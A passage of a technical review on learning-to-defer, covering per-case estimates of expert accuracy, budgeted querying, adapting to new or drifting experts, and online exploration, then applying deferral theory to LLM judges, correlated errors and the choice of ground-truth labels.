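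A fixed k can also bring in people who know nothing about the case. Verma and colleagues therefore used conformal prediction to vary the size of the group with the input. The group should contain the best expert with a set probability, such as 90%. They tested this on CIFAR-10 with ten simulated experts, some of whom were always right on a given class. Their first version chose groups that were too large, especially when the other experts were sometimes right by chance. An adjusted version chose almost exactly the experts who were always right. When there were only one or two such experts, a majority vote of the chosen group was right about 90% of the time, compared with less than 80% for a vote of the five highest-ranked experts. With three or more reliable experts, the two methods did equally well.

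*Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, from March 2026, adds to the deferral decision a choice of what information the expert sees. A hospital might send a radiologist the X-ray alone or pay to retrieve the patient's history as well. Suppose radiologist A is right 80% of the time from the image alone and 82% with the history, while B's figures are 75% and 90%. If the fee for the history is equivalent to 0.05 in accuracy, the best choice is B with the history, which scores 0.85 after the fee. A system that first picked the better reader of the image alone would choose A, reject the history because it improves A's accuracy by only 0.02, and score 0.80. Finding the best choice requires comparing combinations of expert and information, based on how accurate each expert is with each kind of information.

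## Estimating each expert's skill case by case, 2023 to 2026

The rules for choosing among experts all need Acc_j(x), the accuracy of expert j on the case at hand. An expert's overall accuracy can be a poor substitute. For example, if 90% of cases are common, a radiologist who is right on 95% of common cases and 50% of rare ones has an overall accuracy of 90.5%. A classifier that is right on 92% of common cases and 70% of rare ones has an overall accuracy of 89.8%. A system that uses only the radiologist's overall accuracy keeps the common cases, because 92% is higher than 90.5%, and hands her the rare ones, because 70% is lower, even though she is better than the classifier on common cases and worse on rare ones. The system is right 87.8% of the time, less often than either the classifier or the radiologist alone. If it used her accuracy on each group, it would do the opposite and be right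 92.5% of the time.

A network can learn the expert's accuracy on each type of case from a record of her past answers, each marked right or wrong, using the one-vs-all method's yes-or-no loss for the expert. For a group of cases that the network cannot distinguish, its best estimate is the share she got right. It can therefore learn 0.95 for common cases and 0.50 for rare ones if it can distinguish the two from the input and the record includes enough rare cases.

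The expert's record also contains few rare cases. Among 1,000 past answers, about 100 are for rare cases, and the share she got right will usually be within ten points of her true accuracy of 50%. Among 50 past answers, only about five are for rare cases, and she has a 19% chance of getting at least four of those five right. The system would then estimate her accuracy on such cases at 80% or more and defer cases that it should keep.

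Estimates for each case also help when experts have limited time. A hospital can rank scans by the difference between the two accuracies, as Raghu and colleagues did, and send the radiologist only as many as she can read. With several radiologists, it can raise the fee c_j for anyone who receives too many scans until the rule sends them a manageable number.

### Missing answers

Most loss functions for deferring to several experts require every expert's answer on every training case, which few hospitals could supply. One solution is to fill in the missing answers, as Mozannar and Sontag did for CIFAR-10H. *Learning to Defer to a Population* (Tailor, Patra and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 method by Hemmer and colleagues that uses a model to do this. But filled-in answers contain no new information about the expert. If a radiologist happened to get four of five rare cases right, a model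 trained on those five will probably fill in correct answers for her on most other rare cases. The deferral rule will then treat an estimate based on five readings as if it were based on hundreds.

A loss can also omit missing answers. Tailor and colleagues sum their loss over only the experts who answered each case, so two cases may have answers from entirely different experts. This works if the input explains why an answer is missing. If her colleagues send the radiologist only scans they found difficult, for reasons the image does not show, her record will understate her accuracy on other scans.

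When the expert is a paid service, such as a large language model, the developer can choose which answers to buy. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (October 2025) describes a method that starts with labelled cases and buys at most one expert's answer for each. The method keeps a set of candidate deferral rules. For each case, it picks an expert at random and calculates how much the candidates' losses would differ if that expert were right. It then buys the answer with a probability equal to the largest difference, which is between 0 and 1. If the candidates all agree, the answer could not help to choose between them, so the method does not buy it.

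The algorithm gives more weight to answers it was unlikely to buy, so that the purchased answers still represent all the cases. With four experts and a buying probability of 0.2, the chance of buying a particular expert's answer is 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05, so that answer gets a weight of 1/0.05 = 20. After each case, the algorithm discards any candidate whose weighted loss is clearly above the lowest.

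With high probability, the best candidate survives and the chosen rule's surrogate loss approaches that of the best one. This guarantee needs a lot of data. With 2,048 candidates, four experts and 95% confidence, the main bound on the difference is 1.73 after 10,000 cases, which is uninformative because the loss cannot exceed 1. After a million cases, the bound is 0.19. A second result limits the number of purchases, assuming that at least one expert is right on every case. If the best candidate has almost no surrogate loss, this limit grows roughly with the square root of the number of cases. Otherwise, it also contains a term proportional to the number of cases, so the savings may be much smaller.

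On ten public datasets, the algorithm was about as accurate as a baseline that collected every expert's answer on every case. It requested roughly 35% to 40% as many answers on the datasets with two experts and less than 30% as many on those with more. Much of this reduction comes from the limit of one answer per case, which alone cuts the number of answers to 50% with two experts and to 4% with 26. Because the baseline collected every answer, the results do not show how much the algorithm gains over asking one randomly chosen expert about each case. The experts were also simulated, and each one recognised a single class perfectly and guessed on the others, which is much easier to learn than a radiologist's strengths and weaknesses.

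### A new expert

A newly hired radiologist has no record, and a hospital would not want to retrain its system for every new hire. Tailor and colleagues train one system for a population of experts. The system adapts its deferral rule to each new expert using a context set, which is a small set of that person's answers to labelled cases. They suggest that a doctor could provide this set by diagnosing a few old cases before starting a shift.

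A simpler system that treats each newcomer as an average expert can defer cases to someone who is almost always wrong. Tailor and colleagues show this in a simulation with two labels and three experts, who are right 1%, 80% and 95% of the time. In one group of cases, the labels are evenly mixed, so no classifier can be right more than half the time. The experts' average accuracy is 58.7%, so a rule based on the average would send these cases even to the worst expert. With a context set of 60 answers, their system deferred the whole mixed group to the best expert and nothing to the worst.

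A network converts each past case, with its label and the expert's answer, into a list of numbers. The system averages these lists into a summary of the expert, and the deferral score depends on both the summary and the new case. The system trains on context sets from many experts and learns which past answers predict success on which new cases. A plain average gives every past case the same weight, so a second version uses attention, which gives more weight to past cases resembling the new one. For a rare scan, this version can rely mainly on the radiologist's earlier rare scans.

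Tailor and colleagues also tried fine-tuning, which trains a system for the average expert and then adjusts it by gradient descent on the context set. Fine-tuning was slow when the expert changed often. Processing 5,000 images took 248 seconds, compared with about 15 seconds for the summary network, although that network took nearly four times as long to train.

The main tests used CIFAR-10, traffic signs and skin lesions. Each simulated expert was always right on one class, or on five of the 43 traffic-sign classes. On the other classes, the expert was right with a probability that the researchers varied from 0.1 to 0.95, and otherwise guessed. The researchers trained the system on ten experts, then tested it on five of them and five new ones. Its context sets contained 50 answers, or 140 for skin lesions.

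The adaptive systems outperformed a system trained for the average expert by the widest margin when the experts differed most, and the summary network did better than fine-tuning. The margin shrank as the experts became more alike, because the average then described each of them well.

To test attention, the researchers merged the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 into 20 groups of five. Each expert knew three of the five classes in each of four groups, but the labels in the context set gave only the group. The system therefore had to infer from the images which classes within a group the expert knew. The version with attention did this better than the version with a plain average.

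These results depend on the new expert coming from the same population as the training experts. The simulated experts also had simple strengths, which made a small context set more informative. Fifty answers include about five for each CIFAR-10 class, which is enough to notice that someone never makes a mistake on ships. Five answers would be much less useful for telling whether a radiologist is right on 60% or 80% of rare scans.

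### Experts who change over time

Even a long record of an expert's decisions can become out of date within a day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a workshop in which 197 radiologists interpreted mammograms with a specificity of 82.7% in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning. The paper also examines the 2,571 people who each labelled 200 images for CIFAR-10H. This task was easy, and only 18 of them, fewer than 1%, were more than 10 percentage points less accurate in the second half of their session than in the first. Nine of those 18 had passed the dataset's attention checks.

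If Acc_t(x) is the expert's accuracy at time t, the best rule is to defer when

Acc_t(x) ≥ max η_y(x).

Tracking time helps only if the expert is sometimes better than the classifier and sometimes worse on the same kind of case. In one test on hate speech, a simulated expert began at 100% accuracy and lost five points with each tweet, reaching 55% on the tenth. The expert averaged 77.5% and the classifier about 88%, so a rule based only on these averages would never defer. Deferring the first three tweets in every ten would raise accuracy to about 90%. In the test itself, the system could also tell tweets apart, and its accuracy was 90.7% without tracking time and 92.1% with it.

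Mou and colleagues built two systems around Mozannar and Sontag's softmax loss. One has a separate deferral output for each time step. The other uses a recurrent network, which carries a memory from one case to the next. At each step, this network receives the new case and whether the expert's last answer was right. In training, it receives the result of every expert answer. In use, it receives results only for deferred cases and otherwise keeps the last one it received.

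They tested the systems on CIFAR-10 with three annotators from CIFAR-10H. Annotator 454 was almost perfect for 120 images and then deteriorated sharply. Annotator 1004 had a temporary lapse, and annotator 54 declined more gradually before partly recovering. CIFAR-10H has no annotator answers for the training images, so the researchers turned each annotator's record into an accuracy curve with 50 steps and simulated an expert whose accuracy followed that curve. They also replayed each annotator's 200 real answers. The table gives system accuracy in percent.

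| Annotator | Expert's answers | Ignores time | One output per step | Recurrent | Recurrent, without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 454 | Simulated | 90.4 | 93.8 | 93.7 | 93.3 |
| 454 | Real | 87.7 | 92.2 | 91.5 | 91.2 |
| 1004 | Simulated | 91.5 | 93.5 | 93.7 | 93.6 |
| 1004 | Real | 89.0 | 90.7 | 90.8 | 91.0 |
| 54 | Simulated | 93.9 | 94.9 | 94.8 | 94.8 |
| 54 | Real | 95.3 | 95.6 | 96.1 | 96.0 |

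On the annotators' real answers, the recurrent system's gains were statistically significant for annotators 454 and 1004 but not for annotator 54. However, the accuracy curves used in training came from the same 200 answers that the researchers replayed, so the system had already learned when in the session each annotator would lapse. The replay shows that the gains persist when errors also depend on the image, but it doesn't test whether the system could predict a lapse in a new session.

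Feedback on recent answers could reveal an unexpected lapse, but it added at most 0.4 points in the table. When the researchers lowered the expert's accuracy by an extra 15 points for five steps, feedback helped somewhat more, adding 0.2 to 0.6 points during the drop. Even with feedback, the recurrent system's lead over the system that ignores time shrank from 3.3 to 2.4 points for annotator 454 and from 0.9 to 0.15 for annotator 54.

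For chest X-rays, the researchers took the pattern of drift from a study of 117,402 preliminary reports by trainee radiologists. The similarity between these reports and the final versions fell during each workday and partly recovered around midday, with less recovery late in the week. Because similarity doesn't measure accuracy, they used only the shape of the curve and rescaled it to between 69.5% and 88.5%, the range of individual radiologists' accuracy on CheXpert.

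Drift within that realistic range was too small to change the deferral decisions, so Mou and colleagues exaggerated it until the simulated expert's accuracy ranged from 50% to 100%. Tracking time then raised the average AU-ROC from 0.792 to about 0.837 for general radiology and from 0.774 to about 0.807 for an emergency department. They call this a stress test, not an estimate of real performance. For a hospital, the finding that realistic drift didn't change the decisions may be more informative than these gains, since it suggests that ordinary fatigue may not justify a system that tracks time.

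### Feedback only from deferred cases

Once a system is in use, it gets an expert's answers only on the cases it defers, so some mistakes about the expert's skill can last indefinitely. If the classifier is right on 70% of rare scans and a radiologist on 80%, the system should defer those scans to her. But there is a 26% chance that she gets three or fewer of her first five right. Her estimated accuracy would then be 60% or lower, and a system that simply followed the estimate would stop deferring these scans to her and get no more answers to correct it. Overrating an expert tends to correct itself, because the system keeps deferring and collects more answers, so underrating is more likely to last. Mou and colleagues note that a system that learns only from deferred cases could also miss an expert's recovery from a lapse.

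Occasional random choices can prevent this. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that learns during use and is told only whether its chosen action was right, so after predicting a wrong label it isn't given the correct one. On round t, it chooses at random among all labels and available experts with probability t^(−1/3), capped at one half, and otherwise takes the action with the highest score. The probability falls to 10% by round 1,000 and 1% by round one million.

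As in budgeted querying, unlikely choices get more weight. With four labels and three experts, a 10% exploration rate gives each action other than the favourite a 1.4% chance of being chosen. When one of these actions is chosen and reveals a correct label or an expert's performance, the result counts 70 times. These weights make the estimated loss correct on average but very noisy. When an expert is unavailable, the system leaves out that expert's score and chooses among the remaining actions, so the pool can change from round to round.

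Dang and colleagues measured regret, the amount by which total loss exceeds that of the best fixed linear rule chosen with hindsight. They proved that expected regret grows no faster than T^(2/3) over T rounds, so the bound on average regret per round halves when the number of rounds increases eightfold. The proof assumes that a single rule in the model family minimises the surrogate loss on every round.

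They also proved a faster rate, √T, for when one action's score dominates all the others. The scores are the class probabilities and, for each expert, 1 minus the expected cost of asking. The best action's score must be at least 1 − 1/√T of the total, which is 99% for 10,000 rounds. An expert's score can never be more than half of the total, because it is at most 1 and the class probabilities already add up to 1. The faster rate therefore applies only when the system should always predict a label itself.

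The researchers tested the method on 100,000 news stories in four categories, with three simulated experts who each knew two categories and guessed on the others. The experts' knowledge and availability changed over time. The system sent stories to experts who were usually right about them, and its overall accuracy rose. These experiments used a different update rule from the one in the proofs.

The random choices would be a serious problem in medicine. With a 10% exploration rate, four diagnoses and three doctors, the system would give about 6% of patients a randomly chosen diagnosis. A hospital could limit exploration to qualified doctors. This would require extra consultations, and the proofs are for a system that explores every action.

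### Acting on an uncertain estimate

An estimated accuracy of 0.80 could come from 8 right answers out of 10 or 800 out of 1,000. The 95% confidence interval is about 0.49 to 0.94 with 10 answers and 0.77 to 0.82 with 1,000. If the classifier is right 70% of the time, only the larger sample is enough to decide whether to defer to the expert.

For a single case with nothing to learn afterwards, expected errors depend only on the average of the plausible accuracies, not on the width of the interval. The width matters when the expert's answer will improve later decisions. Trying an expert who might be excellent can then be worthwhile, even if their estimated accuracy is slightly too low to justify choosing them for this case alone. Many online methods add a bonus to uncertain options, which shrinks as evidence accumulates, so exploration favors the options with the least evidence instead of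 being random.

If the system never gets feedback on whether the expert was right, exploration has no benefit. When Tailor and colleagues gave their system no context set, it kept nearly 99% of cases, which they consider the safe choice for an unknown expert. That is reasonable when the classifier is accurate, but even a mediocre expert would do better on cases where the classifier does no better than chance.

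A confidence interval also describes only the chance variation in a record of comparable cases. It can be narrow and wrong if a new scanner produces different images or the expert has changed since the record began. Mou and colleagues tested such a change by running their systems for ten steps beyond the 50 used in training. When annotator 54 was also 10 points less accurate than before, the recurrent system fell 1.6 points below the system that ignored time. The version with one output per step, which reused its last output for the extra steps, stayed slightly ahead.

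### Correcting an expert's answer

The value of asking an expert also depends on how the system uses the answer. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *A Query Is Not a Commitment*, consider a weather model that follows daily changes well but always forecasts too high. Suppose its forecasts are 3 degrees too high on average, with a random error that has a variance of 1. Used unchanged, they have an expected squared error of 10, compared with 4 for the system's own prediction. Subtracting 3 degrees reduces the expected squared error to 1. Even with a penalty of 0.5 for asking, the total is 1.5, so asking is the better choice.

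Their October 2026 method learns such corrections during use. On each round, the system has its own prediction h. It either uses h or chooses an expert and fixes a correction function Δ before paying for the answer M. The final prediction is then

M + Δ(M − h).

The correction depends on how far the expert's answer is from the system's prediction. In the experiments, it is a cubic polynomial, so it can subtract a constant bias or shrink forecasts that are too extreme. The system learns one correction for each expert and a shared one from all experts, which serves as a starting point for new experts. For a given expert, it combines the two according to how well each has worked.

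A partly learned correction can make a useful expert seem not worth the fee. If the system has learned to subtract only 1 of the 3 degrees, the squared error is still 5, or 5.5 with the fee. A system that compared 5.5 with 4 would stop buying forecasts and never finish learning the correction. Montreuil and colleagues proved that the total extra error from unfinished corrections grows only with the logarithm of the number of forecasts bought. Their method uses this limit to estimate how good an expert could become after correction, and adds a bonus when that estimate is uncertain. It also gives less weight to results from unfamiliar situations, where one misleading result could distort the estimate.

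With high probability, the method's total excess loss relative to an ideal system grows no faster than √T · log(T + 1). The ideal system knows all the probabilities and chooses the best expert and correction before seeing the answer. This bound holds if a fixed model describes the best corrections and the expected errors are linear in the available features.

The researchers tested the method on one artificial data stream and three streams of weather data, from Melbourne, Jena and Delhi. Its total of squared error and fees was 1.7% to 7.3% lower than that of the best of seven methods that used the experts' answers unchanged. Most of this gain probably came from the corrections, because a simpler method for choosing experts did equally well on three of the four streams when it used the same correction learner. In Jena and Delhi, the system bought an answer on every scored round at the standard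 fees, so it never had to judge an expert not worth asking. In a separate test on the Jena data, raising the fee fiftyfold cut the share of rounds with a purchase from 96% to 0.1%.

The same idea applies to classification. In the simulation by Tailor and colleagues, the system rightly avoided an expert who was right 1% of the time, but with only two labels, reversing that expert's answers would have made them right 99% of the time. Real experts are rarely so consistently wrong, and none of the experts in the weather tests was a person. The method also needs the true outcome after every round, whether or not it bought an answer. Weather forecasters get this feedback within a day, but a hospital may wait years to learn whether a scan was healthy, and may never find out for some patients.

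## What the theory implies for an AI judge

An AI judge is a language model that gives a verdict on another model's output, such as which of two answers is better or whether an essay meets a criterion. When the judge is likely to be wrong, its operator can send the item to a stronger model or to a person. This is a deferral problem in which the judge is the classifier and the stronger model and the person are the two experts. The input x is the item and the judging instructions, and the label y is the right verdict.

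The proofs of the Bayes rule assume nothing about what the input is or how the classifier works, so they hold for any judge that chooses from a fixed list of verdicts, each either right or wrong. They do not show how accurate a real judge is on a given item or which items it gets wrong. Most of the experiments behind the theory used image classifiers, so we can only infer that their findings apply to judges.

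### One item and three possible deciders

Suppose the judge has a 0.70 chance of picking the better of two answers. A stronger model has a 0.72 chance at a fee of 0.05, and a person has a 0.90 chance at a fee of 0.15.

| Who decides | Chance of the right verdict | Fee | Chance minus fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Stronger model | 0.72 | 0.05 | 0.67 |
| Person | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.75 |

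The person should decide. The stronger model is more accurate than the judge, but its two-point advantage is smaller than its five-point fee. If the person's fee rose above 0.20, or if nobody were available, the judge should keep its own verdict.

Many systems escalate in steps, from the judge to a stronger model and then to a person. If this item went through both steps, the fees would total 0.20 and the net value would fall to 0.70, no better than accepting the judge's own verdict. Consulting the stronger model first makes sense only if its verdict often removes the need to ask the person.

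A stronger model usually reads the same text as the judge, so it could not improve on a perfect judge, as the first section argues. Its advantage comes entirely from the judge's shortcomings. A person may also have information that is not in the text, for example from running the code in an answer or looking up a source.

### What deferring gains

An expert's accuracy is the chance that both the expert and the judge are right plus the chance that only the expert is. The judge's accuracy breaks down in the same way. Subtracting one from the other removes the shared part and leaves the gain from deferring, before any fee:

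gain(x) = P(only the expert is right) − P(only the judge is right)

Deferring is worthwhile when the second model's chance of being right exceeds the first's by more than the fee. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (Jitkrittum et al.) uses this difference in chances as a training target. Each past item gets a value of 1 if only the second model was right, −1 if only the first was, and 0 otherwise. A small network learns to predict this value, and the system defers when the prediction exceeds the fee.

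Items that both models get wrong add nothing to the gain, but the operator still pays the fee. The table shows two ways 100 items might divide if a judge is right on 70 of them and a stronger model is right on 72.

| Outcome | Independent errors | Mostly shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 50.4 | 66 |
| Only the judge right | 19.6 | 4 |
| Only the stronger model right | 21.6 | 6 |
| Both wrong | 8.4 | 24 |
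| Right verdicts if the better one always decides | 91.6 | 76 |

Sending all 100 items to the stronger model gains two right verdicts in either column, because only the two accuracies matter when the system has no way to distinguish between items. If a rule could choose which items to send, the overlap between the judge's errors and the stronger model's would limit the gain. A perfect rule would correct 21.6 of the judge's mistakes if the errors were independent, but only six if they were mostly shared. No real rule reaches these limits, because that would require having the right verdicts in advance.

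Recent measurements suggest that many judges are closer to the second column. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) studied two cheap judges, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which return probabilities over permitted answers and write no text. They gave three language models the items on which Jev had made its 12 most confident errors in each of seven sets. The models repeated Jev's wrong answer in 242 of 252 verdicts (96.0%), compared with about 50.3% expected if their errors were independent of Jev's. More expensive models from the same three vendors repeated it in 94.8%. For the Decider's most confident errors, the share was 86.5%, compared with an expected 47.9%.

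A confidence threshold would keep these items with the cheap judge and leave the errors in place, though deferring the items would have corrected few of those errors. Shared errors also limit how far a cascade can surpass the stronger model, because it gains only when it keeps an item that the cheap judge gets right and the stronger model gets wrong. In Rao and Callison-Burch's best cascades with Jev first, each of the seven sets had at most 14 such items.

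How correlated the judges' errors are depends on which models are used. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured this correlation on pairs of answers. The average was 0.56 among GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which were right about 92% of the time. It was only 0.07 between leading commercial models and small open-weight ones, which were right about 66% of the time.

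These figures imply very different gains from deferral. If two judges each err on 8% of items with a correlation of 0.56, both are wrong on about 4.8%. Deferring every item to the second judge would correct 3.2% of the verdicts and introduce errors in another 3.2%. If the first judge instead errs on 34% of items, the second still errs on 8%, and the correlation is 0.07, deferring every item would correct about 30% of the verdicts and introduce errors in about 4%. Most of that improvement comes from the difference in accuracy. Even a perfect deferral rule here could do only about four points better than the stronger judge alone.

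Adding more models may not help with the remaining errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine judges were wrong on 5.1% of the items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number of such items in the whole test would have been less than one. Escalating these items from one of the nine judges to another would have cost money without correcting any errors.

A judge can also share errors with the model it is judging. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined judges that graded other models' answers to questions with known solutions. The judges accepted wrong answers that they would have given themselves, and so overstated the accuracy of weaker models. A judge's accuracy on an item therefore depends partly on which model wrote the answer, so a deferral rule may work better if it has that information.

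### When the judge's confidence is enough

A confidence threshold is much simpler than a learned rule, and Jitkrittum and colleagues proved a condition under which it is as accurate as the best possible rule at every rate of deferral. The condition is that ranking the items by the judge's chance of being right gives the same order as ranking them by how far the judge's accuracy exceeds the stronger model's. The simplest case is when the stronger model is equally accurate on every item.

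Suppose the judge is right on 95% of easy items, 80% of medium ones and 60% of hard ones, and the stronger model adds 2, 8 and 15 points. Deferring gains most on the items where the judge is least confident, so a confidence threshold works. Now suppose both models do poorly on the hard items, and the stronger one adds only 2 points there. If each deferral carries a fee of 0.05, equal to 5 points of accuracy, the system should defer only the medium items, but any threshold that defers them also defers the hard ones.

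The proof uses the judge's true probability of being right. A real judge's confidence score has to rank items in the same order as that probability, but it doesn't have to equal it. On one set of learner essays, Rao and Callison-Burch found that Jev's confidence separated right verdicts from wrong ones no better than chance. A threshold on that score would have deferred essays more or less at random.

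In 2023, Jitkrittum and colleagues described three situations in which a threshold can fail and tested each with small image classifiers. In one, the first model was trained on all the ImageNet classes, while the second was a specialist trained on every dog image but as few as 2% of the others. The threshold sent the specialist many images it could not classify. A rule trained on the difference between the two models learned to defer mainly dog images, and its advantage over the threshold was greatest when the system deferred few images. When the second model was trained on all the images, the learned rule was hardly better than the threshold.

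The second situation was label noise, where the training images in 10 or 25 of CIFAR-100's 100 classes had random labels. Both models did badly on those classes, so deferring the images to the second model was wasteful. The threshold deferred them anyway because the first model's confidence was low, while the learned rules kept them with the first model.

The third was a change in class frequencies between training and use. Some classes had 500 training images and the rest had 50, but the test set had the same number of images from every class. The larger model performed better on the rare classes, and a learned rule identified and deferred them.

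AI judges plausibly face similar situations, though this is an inference. A stronger model may be much better at checking code but no better at assessing tone. Some pairs of answers are so close that human preferences between them are almost random, so neither model can predict the verdict reliably. Operators often test a judge on answers from older models before using it on answers from new ones.

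A learned rule can overfit. In one ImageNet test, a rule whose network had hidden layers of only 64 and 16 units fitted its training images well but did badly on new ones. If the second model's errors are unpredictable, the learned estimate of its accuracy becomes a constant, and the rule reduces to a confidence threshold. The 2023 rules used only the first model's class probabilities, which are 100 or more numbers for an image classifier but a single number for a judge with two verdicts. A learned rule for such a judge probably needs other features of the item, such as its subject or length.

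### What counts as the right verdict

Doctors can use a biopsy to check an X-ray reading, but the operator of an AI judge often has no comparable way to check which of two answers is more helpful. The operator therefore has to decide what counts as correct, and that choice can change which items the system should defer.

If the right verdict is by definition whatever one particular person says, and the system defers to that same person, that person is never wrong. The theorem by Madras and colleagues implies that the Bayes rule then reduces to Chow's rule, so the system can decide when to defer using only a confidence threshold.

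Treating the person as always right can reverse decisions. If the judge has a 0.80 chance of being right and the person's fee is 0.15, the system defers, because deferring to a perfect person has a net value of 1 − 0.15 = 0.85. If a separate source of truth shows that the person is right 90% of the time, the net value falls to 0.75 and the judge should keep the item. Treating the person as always right also requires the recorded label to match the verdict they give on deferral, but someone who judges the same pair twice may choose differently the second time.

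Teams more often define truth as a majority vote, as *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) does. If ten annotators split 6 to 4 on an item, a randomly chosen annotator agrees with the majority 60% of the time. A judge with a 70% chance of matching the majority should keep that item even if asking a person costs nothing. If the split is 9 to 1, the annotator agrees with the majority 90% of the time, and asking may be worthwhile.

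In one such task, from *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people chose the more persuasive of two arguments. On average, 65.2% of the annotators sided with the majority, while a language model matched the majority 72.0% of the time. Sending every pair to a single person instead of the model would therefore have lowered agreement with the majority. Deferral could still have helped on pairs where people largely agreed and the model was often wrong.

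Such results do not show that the model understands persuasion better than people do. A vote cancels out much of the variation between individuals, so a judge that predicts the common answer can match the vote better than most voters do. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that language models generally agreed more with the majority of three human coders than with the individual coders. Aggregating the models' answers also tended to increase their agreement with individual people.

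Counting a person's own vote towards the majority makes that person seem more accurate. If three annotators each toss a coin, each one matches the majority 75% of the time, although an outsider would match it only 50% of the time. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, avoid this by leaving out one annotator at a time and comparing both that person and the model with the rest. Their test needs at least three annotators and 50 to 100 items. It subtracts an allowance for the higher cost of human work from the human's score, much as deferral subtracts c. But it gives one answer for the whole task, not the item-by-item answers that a deferral rule needs.

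A judge's estimate of how often it will match the majority may also be wrong. In Jung and colleagues' test on chatbot answers, GPT-4-turbo matched the majority 72.4% of the time, and the average gap between its stated probability and its accuracy was 21.7 points, mostly because of overconfidence. If a judge's stated probability is 0.90 but its true chance of matching is 0.70, the system in the worked example would let the judge decide an item that should go to the person.

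### Whose majority, and which question

Changing the annotators can change which labels count as correct. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compared crowdworkers with screened experts on pairs of chatbot answers. The two groups chose opposite winners on 9.2% of the 2,885 pairs where each group was unanimous. These pairs were probably easier than most, since the two experts who judged each pair disagreed on 50.1% of the full set.

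Three language models that Jha tested as judges agreed more often with the crowdworkers than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. A difference of that size can change whether the judge or the person should answer. If replacing expert labels with crowd labels raised the judge's measured accuracy from 0.70 to 0.76, it would exceed the person's net value of 0.75, assuming the person's measured accuracy stayed the same.

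The rounding of scores can also matter. For the learner essays, Rao and Callison-Burch averaged the human ratings and rounded to the nearest level, and 46.8% of the averages fell exactly halfway between two levels. On average, the Decider's scores were 0.46 levels too low when halves were rounded up and almost exactly right when they were rounded down. Some of the shared errors described above may have a similar origin. Of Jev's 72 most confident errors on items with several raters, 62 were on items where the raters disagreed. The judges may also have lacked scoring conventions that the raters knew. In that case, a stronger model reading the same text would repeat the errors, but adding the conventions to the instructions might remove them.

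Sometimes more than one verdict is reasonable. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, distinguish asking people to choose one option from asking them to mark every option they find acceptable. Ten people might all find both verdicts on a comment acceptable and still split 6 to 4 when forced to choose. If the majority's choice counts as the right answer, four of them are wrong. If any acceptable verdict counts as right, all ten are right, the judge is right whichever verdict it gives, and paying for a second opinion gains nothing.

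In a test on toxic comments with five commercial models, Guerdan and colleagues found that common validation methods selected a judge that performed 34% worse than the one selected by a method that allowed for several reasonable ratings. Their work concerns the choice of a judge, but the deferral rule can also allow for several acceptable verdicts. The derivation of the Bayes rule still works if a verdict's accuracy is defined as the chance that it is among the acceptable ones. These chances need not add up to 1, because more than one verdict can be acceptable.

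### When people cannot check the item

People may not be able to tell whether a long proof is valid or a large program is secure, so their own labels can't be used to measure their accuracy. Suppose nine out of ten reviewers miss the same flaw and call a proof valid. If the majority label is treated as the truth, 90% of the reviewers appear to be right, although only 10% are. A stronger model that finds the flaw is marked wrong, and the system learns to send such proofs to the reviewers.

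The rate at which reviewers agree is not enough to determine their accuracy. If two people judge independently and each is right with probability p, they agree on a yes-or-no verdict with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 0.82 whether p is 0.90 or 0.10. If their errors are not independent, many other accuracies could produce the same rate of agreement.

The operator needs some items whose correct verdicts are known independently. These could be proofs with deliberately inserted errors, programs with reliable tests, or forecasts whose outcomes are now known. The operator can also measure an ordinary reviewer against a panel with much more time and better tools, treating the panel's verdicts as the truth. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small trusted set to measure judges' accuracy and shared mistakes. Such a set helps measure performance on difficult items only if it contains items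 that are difficult in the same way, and inserted errors may be easier to find than natural ones.

### The data a team needs

To apply the rule, a team needs a random sample of the items the judge will be used on. For each item, the team should record the judge's verdict and confidence, the stronger model's verdict, the verdict of a person like those who will handle deferred items, and the correct verdict from a source other than that person. The person should work under the same time limits and with the same tools as in normal use. The team also has to express both fees in errors, which means deciding how many wrong verdicts it would accept to save 100 human reviews.

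All three of Jha's judges reversed their verdicts on 24% to 45% of pairs when the order of the answers changed, so the team should test both orders. Jha also recommends keeping each annotator's label, because the majority label alone doesn't show how often one person matches it. Dates and model versions also matter for the estimates because vendors update models, while most work on deferral, as Mou and colleagues stress, assumes that an expert's reliability never changes.

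Estimating a small gain takes many items. In the table of 100 items above, the stronger model's advantage was two points. Measuring it to within two points either way, with 95% confidence, takes about 960 items if the errors are mostly shared and about 3,950 if they are independent, because the result varies more when the two models disagree more often. A team that wants separate estimates for code, mathematics and style needs that many items for each. Jitkrittum and colleagues also bound the excess loss of learned rules. If the network can represent the true gain, the bound shrinks roughly with the fourth root of the sample size, so halving it takes about 16 times as many items.

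Human work is the most expensive part. Once an item has a trusted verdict, a team can test any number of models on it and pay only to run them. The team can therefore choose between the judge and a stronger model before collecting verdicts from the reviewers who would handle deferred items.

### When a team can train the judge jointly

Joint training requires access to the judge's parameters and a probability for every permitted verdict. A commercial model that returns only a verdict and an explanation provides neither, so a team using one has to train the deferral rule separately. The Decider, which builds on an open model with 27 billion parameters, meets both requirements because its weights are public and it returns a probability for each answer. A team could add an output for each expert and fine-tune the model with one of the consistent losses described earlier.

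The team would also need enough items with an expert's answer. The Decider's training data had 626,033 rows, far more than most teams could send to human reviewers. It is easier to get that many answers from a stronger model. If the experts are people, the team could train a second model to predict the missing results, as Mozannar and Sontag did for images.

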